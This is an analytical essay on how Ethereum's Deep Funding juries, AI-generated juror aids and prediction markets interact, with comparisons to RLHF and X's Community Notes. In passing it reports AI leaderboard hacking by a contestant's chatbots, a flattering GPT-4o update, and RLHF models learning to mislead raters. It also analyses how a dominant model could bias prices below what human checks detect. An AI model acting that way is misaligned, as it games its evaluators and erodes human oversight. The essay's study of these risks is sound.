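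Suppose the pool undervalues the library by 0.6 points and the software takes off another 0.4. The panel includes two cryptographers, who add back 0.5, so the verdict is 2.5%. If traders know who the jurors are, the price moves to about 2.5%. If they don't, it moves to 2%, which is further from the true 3%. A larger jury would shrink only the panel's deviation of 0.5 points.

Secrecy does make it harder for models to exploit jurors' quirks, which can be profitable. In Kleros's film trial, the judge's own ChatGPT, which remembered his tastes, forecast his ratings better than the market did. But quirks are hard to exploit when each juror has answered only a few questions. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a team from Bhutan describes trying to model the trial run's jurors as people with different tastes. The team discarded the votes of occasional jurors, whose preferences would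 seldom appear in the hidden votes, and its predictions got worse. With so few votes, each one was more useful as evidence of what jurors in general think than of one juror's tastes.

### What contestants learned without names

Contestants in the GG24 round had a good deal of evidence about jurors in general. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant in the contest on project weights says he multiplied each project's score by a factor for its category, from 1.3 for analytics tools to 2.5 for the programs that execute Ethereum's transactions. He set the factors by comparing projects' popularity on GitHub with an earlier jury's ranking. The factors should carry over to a new jury drawn from the same community.

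Another entrant reduced the weights of libraries that seemed to come from large companies, on the theory that the jurors were independent developers who would favour small community projects. The best-known example was TypeScript, Microsoft's programming language, which the toolkit Hardhat depends on. When the organisers published the jury's weights for Hardhat's dependencies, TypeScript was missing, and entrants treated its weight as zero. One concluded that jurors were allocating money by need, since "Microsoft does not need a GG24 slice". But the same entrant noted that jurors in the trial run had mostly written about technical importance. The zero may reflect a preference the jurors shared or only a gap in the data.

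In the contest on originality scores, an entrant could learn the jury's average from one submission. The contest graded submissions by average absolute error, so submitting zero for all 98 projects would return the jury's mean, 0.7688. This equals the average of the 16 originality scores that the organisers later published. The example scores given to entrants at the start averaged only 0.51. If projects had equal weights and these averages held for all of them, dependencies would receive about $81,000 of the $350,000 under the jury's average and about $171,000 under the example average.

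The jurors may have been generous, or the example scores may have been too low. One entrant had a language model score all 98 projects, and its scores averaged 0.72, which favours the second explanation. The 16 published projects are mostly well known, so the true average for the others may be lower. Traders could profit from knowing that the jurors' scores were high, whether or not those scores were right.

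Showing that a regularity is a bias requires some independent knowledge of w, which Yeung and colleagues concede nobody can measure in practice. One entrant found that jurors gave slightly lower weights to projects with a high PageRank, a measure of how central a project is in the dependency graph. The cryptography library blst, for example, has 26 dependents but received only a moderate weight. Jurors may undervalue software that few people see, or they may have good reasons to put Ethereum's specifications and main programs first, although little other code depends on them. Another entrant calculated PageRank with the graph's own weights and found that it was his best single predictor of the jury's weights, so the regularity itself is in doubt.

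There is less evidence that jurors simply reward fame. One entrant fitted several public signals to the jury's dependency weights and found that including counts of GitHub stars and copies made his predictions worse.

### Advice on the jurors' screens

Niemerg's voting app, Verdict, shows two kinds of AI advice beside each pair of projects, and *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes how he made them. The first is a one-paragraph summary of each project, which a language model wrote from the project's introductory page and another model's research report. Without further guidance, the model wrote promotional text, so Niemerg also gave it the project's place in a ranking and four examples of how strong the language should be at different ranks.

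The ranking came from Gasquez's weights for the 98 projects, in a version based on Elo, the rating method used in chess. Niemerg chose it because he expected it to be reasonably close to the jurors' views. Gasquez is also a contestant, so one competitor's view of the projects shaped what the jurors read. Another contestant used a public set of Gasquez's rankings, including one based on Elo, as inputs to his model.

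The second kind of advice is a recommendation that names a winner, says by what multiple it wins, and explains the choice. Niemerg first tried simulating the ten most active jurors, but the simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first in the alphabet and to answer "five times" whatever the projects. He therefore used the ranking to work out which project should win and by how much, then gave this answer to a language model and had it write the reasons, telling it to disagree with the answer less than 10% of the time. When the summary and the recommendation support each other, a juror may take them for two opinions, but both follow the same ranking.

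Such advice can make the wrong model win a contest. Suppose that unaided jurors would agree with the ranking in 70% of comparisons and with a rival model in 75%, and that the ranking and the rival agree with each other in 65%. Suppose also that the advice always follows the ranking, and that jurors adopt it without further thought in a random 30% of comparisons. The ranking then matches 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 79% of the verdicts and the rival matches 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 72%, so the rival loses even though it better predicts the jurors' own opinions.

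The order in which jurors see the projects may also affect their answers. Before comparing pairs, each juror picks the three most valuable projects from a list of 98 that Verdict sorts by estimated value. One juror said the projects at the top got disproportionate attention. Niemerg says he intended this, so that the projects likely to receive the most money would have the most data. The three picks imply 285 comparisons, because each chosen project beats the other 95, so the sorting may influence far more than three answers.

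### A dependency table with the answers filled in

Advice shaped the answers on dependencies even more directly. Maintainers saw a table of everything their project depends on, already filled in with weights from Niemerg's AI system, and changed the numbers they disagreed with. Niemerg estimates that they corrected perhaps four to seven entries. The same weights set the opening prices of the dependency markets, so the opening price is exactly right if a maintainer changes nothing. He describes the AI model and the jurors' tool as having "ended up reinforcing each other".

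One contestant reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few values, so he treated the published AI weights as his strongest prior and would abandon them only on good evidence. Shortly before the contest closed, the organisers published the jury's weights for the dependencies of three projects: Hardhat, Prysm (one of the programs that run Ethereum's network) and Checkpointz (a smaller tool for people who run such programs). An entry's public score was its total absolute error on each project, averaged over the three. As in the contest on project weights, halving this score gives the share of the money that the entry put in the wrong place.

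| Entry | Public score | Money in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all dependencies | 1.54 | 77% |
| AI weights, unchanged | 0.35 | 17% |
| One entrant's 22-feature model, tuned on the published weights | 0.36 | 18% |
| Best score that an entrant reports from before publication | 0.16 | 8% |
| The 22-feature model's successor, with instructions written after publication | 0.075 | 4% |
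| Published weights, copied | 0 | 0% |

The AI weights alone put 83% of the money where the jury did. The entrant who reached 0.16 also started from these weights, then adjusted them for how widely projects use each library and how much money the library attracted in the main contest. The 22-feature model used more than 500 queries to language models and a count of how often each project's code uses each library, but did slightly worse than the unadjusted AI weights.

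The fall from 0.36 to 0.075 is weak evidence that anyone can predict jurors. The entrant studied the published weights, worked out why his model had missed them, and put the explanation into instructions for language models. For Prysm, the instructions said that three named libraries were equally important and should get about 20% each, which is what the jury had given them. One model replied with exactly 20% for each, and another gave 15.4%. The entrant maintains that the models reached their answers independently, by following his reasoning about the software. The scores on the 80 projects without published weights will be a better test, since he couldn't see the jury's answers for those.

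Another entrant trained a model on the difference between the AI weights and the jury's. A dependency's rank in the AI table accounted for 60% of the model's feature importance (how much each input contributes to the predictions), and all the inputs from the table together accounted for 77%. Because the model predicted only the corrections, these figures mainly show that the table's ranking indicates where maintainers made changes. The size and direction of those changes were harder to learn. When the entrant trained the model on two projects and tested it on the third, its errors totaled about 0.63 per project, nearly twice those of the unchanged AI weights. Maintainers' corrections seem to reflect facts about their own software, and three projects are too few for a model to learn them.

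The maintainers of Prysm and Hardhat probably typed in their largest shares by hand. Prysm's top four are 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and Hardhat's top six are 32%, 11%, 11%, 7%, 6% and 6%. The AI system's fitted weights are unlikely to have come out so round. These shares account for about 70% of the money for each project. The typical remaining dependency has a share of around 0.05%, a figure few people would type. Checkpointz's largest shares aren't round, so its maintainers may have changed less.

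Even when a maintainer types a new number, it may be biased toward the one it replaced. Suppose a maintainer would have written 20% on a blank form, but the table shows the AI's 10% and the maintainer enters 12%. The AI's error then appears to be two points instead of ten. A trader who knew that the maintainer's real opinion was 20% would earn only a fifth of what that knowledge should be worth, and would have little reason to look for such errors.

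### The case for the aids

Jurors praised the summaries more than any other feature, and one called them "the BEST part of the app". Several who might otherwise have skipped unfamiliar projects read the summary and voted. The dependency table solved a worse problem. In the trial run, maintainers had to compare pairs such as a vital cryptography library and a code formatter, and the attempt largely failed. With the table, several said that the AI had found the top three to five dependencies in nearly every case. They still disagreed with it where they knew more. One argued that a library deserved a much larger share because it would matter in coming changes to Ethereum that the AI had no information about.

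Aids can also bring verdicts closer to the true value. If the right answer for the cryptography library is 3%, a juror who has never heard of it and would give it 1% gets closer by moving toward an AI's 2.5%. But the same advice spoils the verdict as a test of the AI, because the juror's answer now depends partly on the model it is supposed to check. An organiser who wants only a fair division of the money might accept this, though one who uses the verdicts to choose among models or settle bets should not.

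How much the advice influenced jurors is unknown. Niemerg reports no comparison of jurors who saw it with jurors who did not, and jurors' confidence is weak evidence because people can feel surer of a wrong answer. The trial run had no such aids, but it is a poor comparison because it covered fewer projects and had mostly different jurors. Verdict could run a simple experiment by showing the recommendation for a random half of the pairs and hiding it for the rest. If jurors agree with the hidden recommendations 70% of the time and with the visible ones 80%, the organisers would need about 290 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The round had collected about 200 pairs in total by early 2026, enough to reliably detect only a shift of about 16 points or more.

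### Learning to please the raters

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters like to hear that they are right, the reward includes that preference, much as a market price includes b. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

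Training is riskier than forecasting in one respect, because a chatbot in training can try many answers and settle on the kind that raters overrate most, whereas an accurate forecaster reproduces the raters' average bias. Deep Funding's contestants submit only numbers, which jurors never see, so they cannot use their models to flatter jurors. Projects have more scope to influence jurors, since the summaries draw on each project's own introductory page, although Niemerg's ranking limits how much a boastful page can achieve. The people who build the recommender have the most scope. Niemerg invited model builders from earlier contests to supply further recommendations, and a builder who accepted could advise the jurors while betting on their verdicts, though none had supplied any when he wrote.

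Some contestants' AI systems sought the jurors' approval through the scores. Omniacs.DAO, the runner-up in the GG23 forecasting contest, let ChatGPT and Grok choose a strategy. Both favoured changing the entry slightly, checking the public score and continuing in whichever direction helped. The team writes that the AI "wanted to leaderboard hack a bit, and we didn't stop it". When the team posted its account, it was first on the public leaderboard for project weights and third for originality. On dependencies, the same approach ended at 0.343, barely better than the 0.346 of the unchanged AI weights.

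Another entrant compared this strategy with an attempt to understand the projects. He predicted that asking language models how original each project was would work best, but that method had an average error of 0.18, compared with 0.03 for an entry that followed the public scores. Giving every project the jurors' average of 0.77 would also have been more accurate than asking the language models, with an average error of about 0.12 on the 16 published projects.

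### Remedies

The easiest protection is to ask jurors for an answer before showing them any advice. A juror would choose between two projects, then see the recommendation and could revise their choice. The organisers would score models and settle markets on the first answers, and could divide the money using the revised ones. Comparing the two would also show how far the advice moves people, without a separate experiment. The summaries are harder to postpone, because a juror who knows nothing about a project needs some description of it. Niemerg could instead write them without reference to the ranking, though that might bring back the promotional language.

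Maintainers cannot be expected to fill in a blank 70-row table, but they could name their five most important dependencies and give each a share before they see the table. The AI could then divide the rest, where its errors would affect less money. In the three published sets, the top five shares covered 67%, 74% and 99% of the money.

A second panel could judge some of the same questions without the software aids. Comparing the two panels' averages would measure the bias the software creates, but not a bias both panels share. Detecting a shared bias would require jurors from outside the usual pool, such as security auditors or ordinary users. If outsiders gave the cryptography library 3% and the usual jurors gave it 2%, the organisers would know that the groups differ, but not which is right.

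Changing the jurors each round has a similar limit. It makes a model of last year's individuals less useful, but the entrant's factors for each category of software came from an earlier jury and would still apply to the next. New jurors who see the same recommendations will also be influenced in the same way.

Written reasons can help separate a shared preference from a mistake. If several jurors wrote that a library's maker already had enough money, the organisers could decide whether need should count and rewrite the question. The current instructions leave this open. Yeung and colleagues' definition of a weight refers to credit, and Niemerg told his AI system to consider such things as what would break without the library and how hard it would be to replace, but neither mentions need. Reasons written beside an AI's explanation may only repeat it, so jurors should write theirs before they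 see the recommendation.

New questions will test entries like the one that scored 0.075, because there are no published answers to copy. Copying the AI table will still work, since it covers every project in the contest and maintainers will start from it on the new questions too. One entrant found that earlier submissions had correlations of about 0.99 with one another on the unpublished weights, which suggests that most had a common starting point.

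Organisers can deal with copying by paying only for improvement over the AI table. A market that opens at the table's weights does this automatically, whereas a contest can give a prize to a slightly edited copy of the table. But as long as maintainers edit the same table that sets the opening prices, traders will profit mainly by guessing which few entries they will change.

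## How much the human judgments change the outcome

The argument for a jury is that a few human verdicts keep human values in charge of thousands of answers that models produce. It depends on four claims, and all of them have to hold:

1. Jurors' verdicts express the values of the people the system serves.
2. Paying on a sample of those verdicts rewards models that share the values.
3. The rewarded models set the prices.
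4. The prices set the outcome.

Jurors' influence on who gets the money can shrink at several steps, and the reductions multiply. Suppose jurors disagree with a model's starting weights, but the advice on their screens hides 30% of the disagreement. If traders foresee half of the rest and have only enough money to move prices a fifth of the way, then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 7%, of the disagreement affects who gets the money.

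### From values to money

Few people have an opinion on what a cryptography library is worth to Ethereum before they are asked. Gitcoin's page for the GG24 round tells jurors to judge a project's value to Ethereum, "past, present and future". A juror with ten minutes may build an answer from that wording, the on-screen summary and the names they recognise. Supporters can reply that people often discover what they value by judging cases, and that a verdict is still the juror's own if they would stand by it after more thought. Organisers could check this by asking jurors some of the same questions a month later, without the aids.

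A model can predict jurors without sharing their values. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one entrant in the first contest explains that he gave up modelling jurors' tastes. He looked for the weights most consistent with the published votes and optimised them for the leaderboard score. This need not matter if the forecasts stay accurate on questions that nobody has judged, which a random sample tests. But the GG24 sample was only partly random. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, each juror chose three projects and the voting app drew seven more, any of which the juror could exchange for another. Jurors could also skip comparisons. They probably skipped projects they didn't know, so the verdicts test models mainly on projects the jurors knew.

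Even a skewed sample of jury verdicts can be enough to reject a meaningless model. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes a system that compares projects using numbers derived from scrambling their names. The system's author calls this a placeholder for a real model. It gives Solidity 1.2% and a well-known contract library 1.3%, when an equal split would give each project 1.02%. Its output passes every formal check, and without verdicts a contest would have no score to rank it below a serious model.

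The link between rewards and prices is weaker. The GG24 organisers plan to publish the judgments, pay the traders and finalise the shares at the same time, so traders' profits from the round cannot affect its prices, though the prospect of profit can. Supporters expect good forecasters to accumulate money over many rounds. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* proposes that builders submit bots that can trade again in later rounds, and that people without technical skills fund past winners to trade for them. This could work, but only the trial run's market has paid anyone so far. In the meantime, organisers influence prices by choosing whom to subsidise. One entrant reports trading with a subsidy of 200 sUSDS (roughly $200), while all trades by early 2026 came to about $1,500.

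Prices also divide money only among projects that somebody has listed. Somebody draws up the ballot in an election too, but voters can usually hold those people responsible, which they can't do with a model whose exclusions nobody reviewed.

### Removing, replacing and reversing the jury

One way to measure a jury's influence is to calculate what fraction of the fund would go to other projects with a different jury. This fraction is half the sum of the absolute differences between the projects' shares under the two juries. The table shows an example with invented shares for three projects.

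| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Money that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual jury | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| No jury | 40% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Another draw of jurors | 47% | 32% | 21% | 3% |
| Reversed verdicts | 31% | 38% | 31% | 19% |

Removing this jury moves 10% of the money, while drawing different jurors from the same pool moves 3%. Most of the jury's effect therefore reflects the views of jurors in that pool. If a different draw had moved 9%, most of the effect would have been due to chance.

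If removing the jury changes little, traders may be ignoring the jurors, or the starting weights may already predict the verdicts so well that the verdicts add nothing. Reversing the verdicts helps to tell these explanations apart. This means swapping the winner and loser in every comparison and telling traders in advance. The announcement will move prices if traders respond to the jurors and leave them unchanged otherwise.

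Contest organisers can estimate much of the jury's effect on a computer, by redrawing or reversing the held-back votes and checking which entry wins. For Deep Funding's markets, the effect of removing the jury is even simpler to estimate. Without a jury, the tokens would never pay out, so honest traders would have no reason to buy them and each project would receive its starting weight. The jury's contribution through trading is therefore at most roughly the gap between the opening and closing weights.

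Contestants had a file of baseline weights, which some of them quote. These may be the market's opening weights. The file gave Foundry 1.9%, and the market gave it 3.3%. If the market opened at the file's weights, trading raised Foundry's share by 1.4 points, worth $4,900. That would be a large effect for so little money. Publishing the opening weights would show whether it happened.

### The GG24 round, step by step

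The table shows the results of the removal test for the jurors in the GG24 round. The last column is for the case where the organisers had announced at the start that there would be no jury.

| Step | Model output that stood unless somebody changed it | Who could change it | Result without the GG24 jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The trial winner's choice of 80 newcomers | Operators, who removed 27 by hand | Same |
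| Dependency lists | A language model's cuts to a database | Niemerg, and maintainers who reported errors | Same |
| Starting weights | The trial winner's weights for projects, Niemerg's AI system for dependencies | Whoever chose the models | Same |
| Trades | Forecasts by builders' models | Anyone with money to trade | Little reason to trade |
| Juror aids | Summaries, recommendations and pre-filled tables | Each juror, for their own answers | No use for them |
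| Acceptance of judgments | None | The committee of three | Nothing to accept |
| Settlement | None, apart from AI weights that maintainers left unchanged | Jurors, the committee and whoever chose the formula | No payouts to traders |

Jurors in the earlier trial run affected both eligibility and the projects' starting weights, because their votes picked the model that the organisers used for both. One contestant found that those votes covered only 43 of the 98 projects in the new round, so the model's weights for the other 55 were extrapolated from the jurors' judgments of other software. The organisers could estimate how much the choice of model mattered by having the runner-up model rank the same 201 candidates. If 75 of its top 80 were also in the winning model's top 80, for example, the trial jurors' votes made little difference to eligibility.

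The dependency lists limit what jurors and traders can do later. By another contestant's count, the 3,677 links belong to only 83 projects, so the other 15 have no listed dependencies. If one of those 15 received an originality score of 0.8, there would be no listed dependency to receive a fifth of its money. Yeung and colleagues report that maintainers complained about missing dependencies as well as irrelevant ones. Traders cannot raise the price of a library that isn't listed, though a maintainer's complaint can get it added.

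Settlement mainly determines what traders earn. According to the status report, the organisers will divide the fund by market value, so a jury verdict that comes after trading ends determines which traders are paid but doesn't change any project's share. The same is true of the committee's decisions. Rejecting a comparison changes a project's share only if the organisers replace the market's weight with the jury's.

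Jurors could have much more influence if traders saw the verdicts before the market closed. In June 2026 the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 projects for use in the modelling contest. If trading was still open and the same votes will settle the market, anyone could have bought the undervalued tokens with little risk. The jury's weights would then have set those prices almost directly, to the extent that traders were willing to spend the money.

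### When few people trade

The designers expected the starting weights to matter. Yeung and colleagues wrote that these weights should be well thought out because they would anchor the views of traders and maintainers. Niemerg built his dependency weights partly so that the results would be reasonable even if few people took part.

In the earlier example of a thin market, $100 moved a project from 1% to 2%, but trades in early 2026 came to only about $15 per project. Spending $15 would move the project to only about 1.2%. If the jury thinks the project deserves 2%, it should receive $7,000, but it would get about $4,200, which is $700 more than its starting weight gives it. Four fifths of the model's error would remain even if traders agreed completely with the jury.

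The jury may override a price if it is volatile or suspicious, or if somebody has paid to have it judged. A starting weight that nobody trades is neither volatile nor suspicious, so the jury is least likely to override a model's weight when no trader has challenged it. The project's maintainer might pay for a verdict if the weight is too low, but nobody has much reason to pay if it is slightly too high. Choosing a few projects at random for the jury to override would fix this gap, and the jury would then set their shares directly.

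According to one passage on Gitcoin's page, an evaluator can override prices; according to another, the round operator can. An override by the operator is still human control, but it is unrelated to the sample of verdicts that the scheme relies on to represent the community.

### One model far ahead of its rivals

If one model becomes much better than the others at predicting the jury, it wins their money, they stop trading, and its forecasts become the prices. At first this changes little, because accurate forecasts of the jury's judgments give the jury what it wants. The danger is that nobody can then check small departures from those judgments.

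Suppose that each originality market pays $1,000 times the quadratic score, and that the leading model correctly predicts the jury would score a project at 0.70. Its owner reports 0.75 because he has an arrangement with the project's maintainer. This costs him $1,000 × 0.05², or $2.50, while the project keeps another $179 if it receives the average award of about $3,570. A rival whose forecasts are typically off by 0.10 would lose money on average by replacing this price with its own forecast. If the rival's errors are unrelated to the arrangement, its best response is to move the price a fifth of the way toward its forecast, which would earn about 50 cents on average. The owner can therefore bias his report by up to roughly the size of his rivals' typical errors without giving anyone much reason to correct it.

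The jury could still catch this by looking at all the verdicts together. A lean of 0.05 in one market is too small to distinguish from the jurors' noise, but the same lean in 50 markets would show up as an average error. A lean in only three or four markets would be much harder to detect.

Results from early 2026 do not suggest that any single forecasting system is close to this position. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament from January to April in which 173 bots answered questions about public events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The top four bots had average scores of 18.9, 18.3, 16.9 and 16.0, with margins of error of about four or five points, so their order could easily be due to luck. A combined forecast from the top ten bots was better than the best bot's, which suggests that the other bots' forecasts included information missing from the best bot's. Adding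 bots ranked below about tenth made the combined forecast worse.

The same tournament shows how quickly the human advantage is shrinking. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecast with that of the top ten bots. The bots scored −1.25, where zero is a tie, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The margin of error for the newer score included zero. Nine of the ten professionals still had higher total scores than any single bot.

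These questions were about events, though, not jurors. In a jury market, a model is more likely to gain a lasting lead through access to the jurors, or to information about them, than through general skill. Its owner might have the jurors' earlier answers, know who they are, or supply the advice on their screens. Publishing the same information would remove such a lead, but more capable rivals would not.

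### Rivals built on the same system

A field can also look competitive when its models share a source. At least three of the GG24 contest's entries on project weights used weights the organisers had supplied. One multiplied each baseline weight by a correction factor, with listed factors from 0.85 to 1.40. Another raised every baseline weight to the same power, which made the shares less equal without changing their order. A third blended its own estimates with supplied sample weights.

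If the file gives a cryptography library 1% and the jury thinks it deserves 3%, the first method can raise the library to about 1.4%, and the second cannot lift it past any project above it in the file. If these are the only entries, the jury can pick between them but cannot get close to 3%. Reversing the jury's verdicts would not change much either. If 0.85 and 1.40 are the smallest and largest factors the first entrant used, his weights can differ from the file's by at most about 12% of the money.

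A ranking also doesn't show an error that every entry shares. If every entry misses the library by about two points, the jury's verdict lowers all their scores by a similar amount, and the winner stays the same. Comparing the verdict with the entries does reveal the error, so organisers should publish how far the whole field missed on each judged question as well as who won.

One independent rival could be enough. In a contest, a model that gives the library 3% gains on everyone else. In a market, its builder can buy the library's tokens at 1% and collect 3%, but the price will move only as far as the builder's money allows. The Metaculus tournament gives some evidence that builders already value independence. The highest-placed open-source bot, which finished 11th, combined several leading models and included xAI's Grok partly because its errors had little in common with the others'. Organisers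 could encourage independence by paying a team to build an entry without seeing the supplied weights.

### Questions that jurors cannot check

Having independent models does not help if jurors cannot recognise the right answer. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy, and jurors get 90% of those right. On the other 20%, appearances mislead them, and they are right only 40% of the time. A model that always gives the correct answer matches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%, of the verdicts. A model that always gives the answer jurors usually prefer matches 84%, although it is wrong on every hard question. Collecting more verdicts makes this second model more likely to win.

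Researchers have tried to make the answers of more capable AI systems easier for people to check. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could help by quoting the text, though, and it is harder to help a judge who cannot follow the explanation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on human ratings made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, without making the model better at the tasks.

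A funding jury could borrow from the debate experiment by letting traders submit evidence. A trader who thinks the jury will undervalue the cryptography library could submit a list of the wallets that use it, with links to the relevant lines of code. A trader on the other side could point out that half of those wallets have no users. Jurors would then decide whether the evidence is true and how much it matters, which is easier than valuing the library from its description. Both traders have money at stake, so each has a reason to find the other's mistakes. But jurors would see only the evidence traders chose to submit, and traders might not submit any in a market of a few dollars.

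How much the jury can contribute also depends on whether a question is about facts or priorities. Models may soon be better than any juror at predicting what would break if a library disappeared. But whether a library should receive less money because Microsoft maintains it depends on what the fund is for. A model can predict how jurors will answer that question, but its greater accuracy about facts does not give it the authority to overrule them.

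### Community Notes and human approval of every note

On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, human ratings determine whether each note appears, even though AI systems write many of them. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues proposed letting AI systems write notes too, with only humans rating them and developers using the ratings to improve the AI writers. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

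*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the feature's developers, reports that their AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful over four weeks in June 2026, while using 22% of the ratings. The number of helpful notes a day has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), an outside test, reports that 13% of its AI writer's notes earned helpful status. That rate was higher than those of about 85% of individual human writers, but lower than the 18% for all human notes in the sample. The paper attributes part of the gap to late submission, which left the AI's notes with fewer ratings.

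If X's raters stopped work, no new notes would appear, because notes, including AI-written ones, stay hidden from the public until raters approve them. Deep Funding's organisers could still divide the money by the market's weights if its jurors stopped, because a model's starting weight stands until somebody changes it.

Models still determine most of what the raters see. The largest feed of candidate posts, which X builds from users' requests and questions, had 682,889 posts over the four weeks. The developers' AI system submitted notes on 8,981 of them (1.3%), and raters found the notes helpful on 946, about one in ten. One model predicts whether a post will earn a helpful note, and it discards about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which human-written notes later succeeded. Another predicts how raters will eventually judge a submitted note and can withdraw it after as few as three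 ratings. Human writers can still add notes to posts that the models skip, and no AI had proposed a note on 30% of the posts with a helpful one.

Raters also control how many notes each AI writer may submit. Miller and colleagues describe a score equal to a writer's helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes over the previous 14 days. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A model that raters like gains influence within two weeks, whereas Deep Funding's traders have waited months to be paid for the first time in the GG24 round.

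The approval rule is a limited safeguard. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need for an alternative, but some may have stopped writing because an AI had already written a note. Raters' time is also scarce, so a note can fail because too few people rate it. Among notes without a verdict, 54% had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the number a note needs to succeed.

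Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a version in which a classifier predicts whether readers will find a note helpful, and the note appears before they have rated it. Readers' reactions would then be used to check the classifier. Readers would see notes sooner, since the human notes in Li and Bakker's study took a median of 5.9 hours to earn helpful status. But because most notes would appear on a model's prediction, X's raters would become something like a spot-checking jury.

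Deep Funding could move closer to X's current rule by having five jurors review each project's market weight before accepting it, and sending the weight to a larger panel if most of them rejected it. For 98 projects, this would take 490 reviews, about as many judgments as the round had already collected by early 2026. Reviewing all 3,677 dependency links the same way would take more than 18,000, so the organisers would still have to rely on a sample for those.
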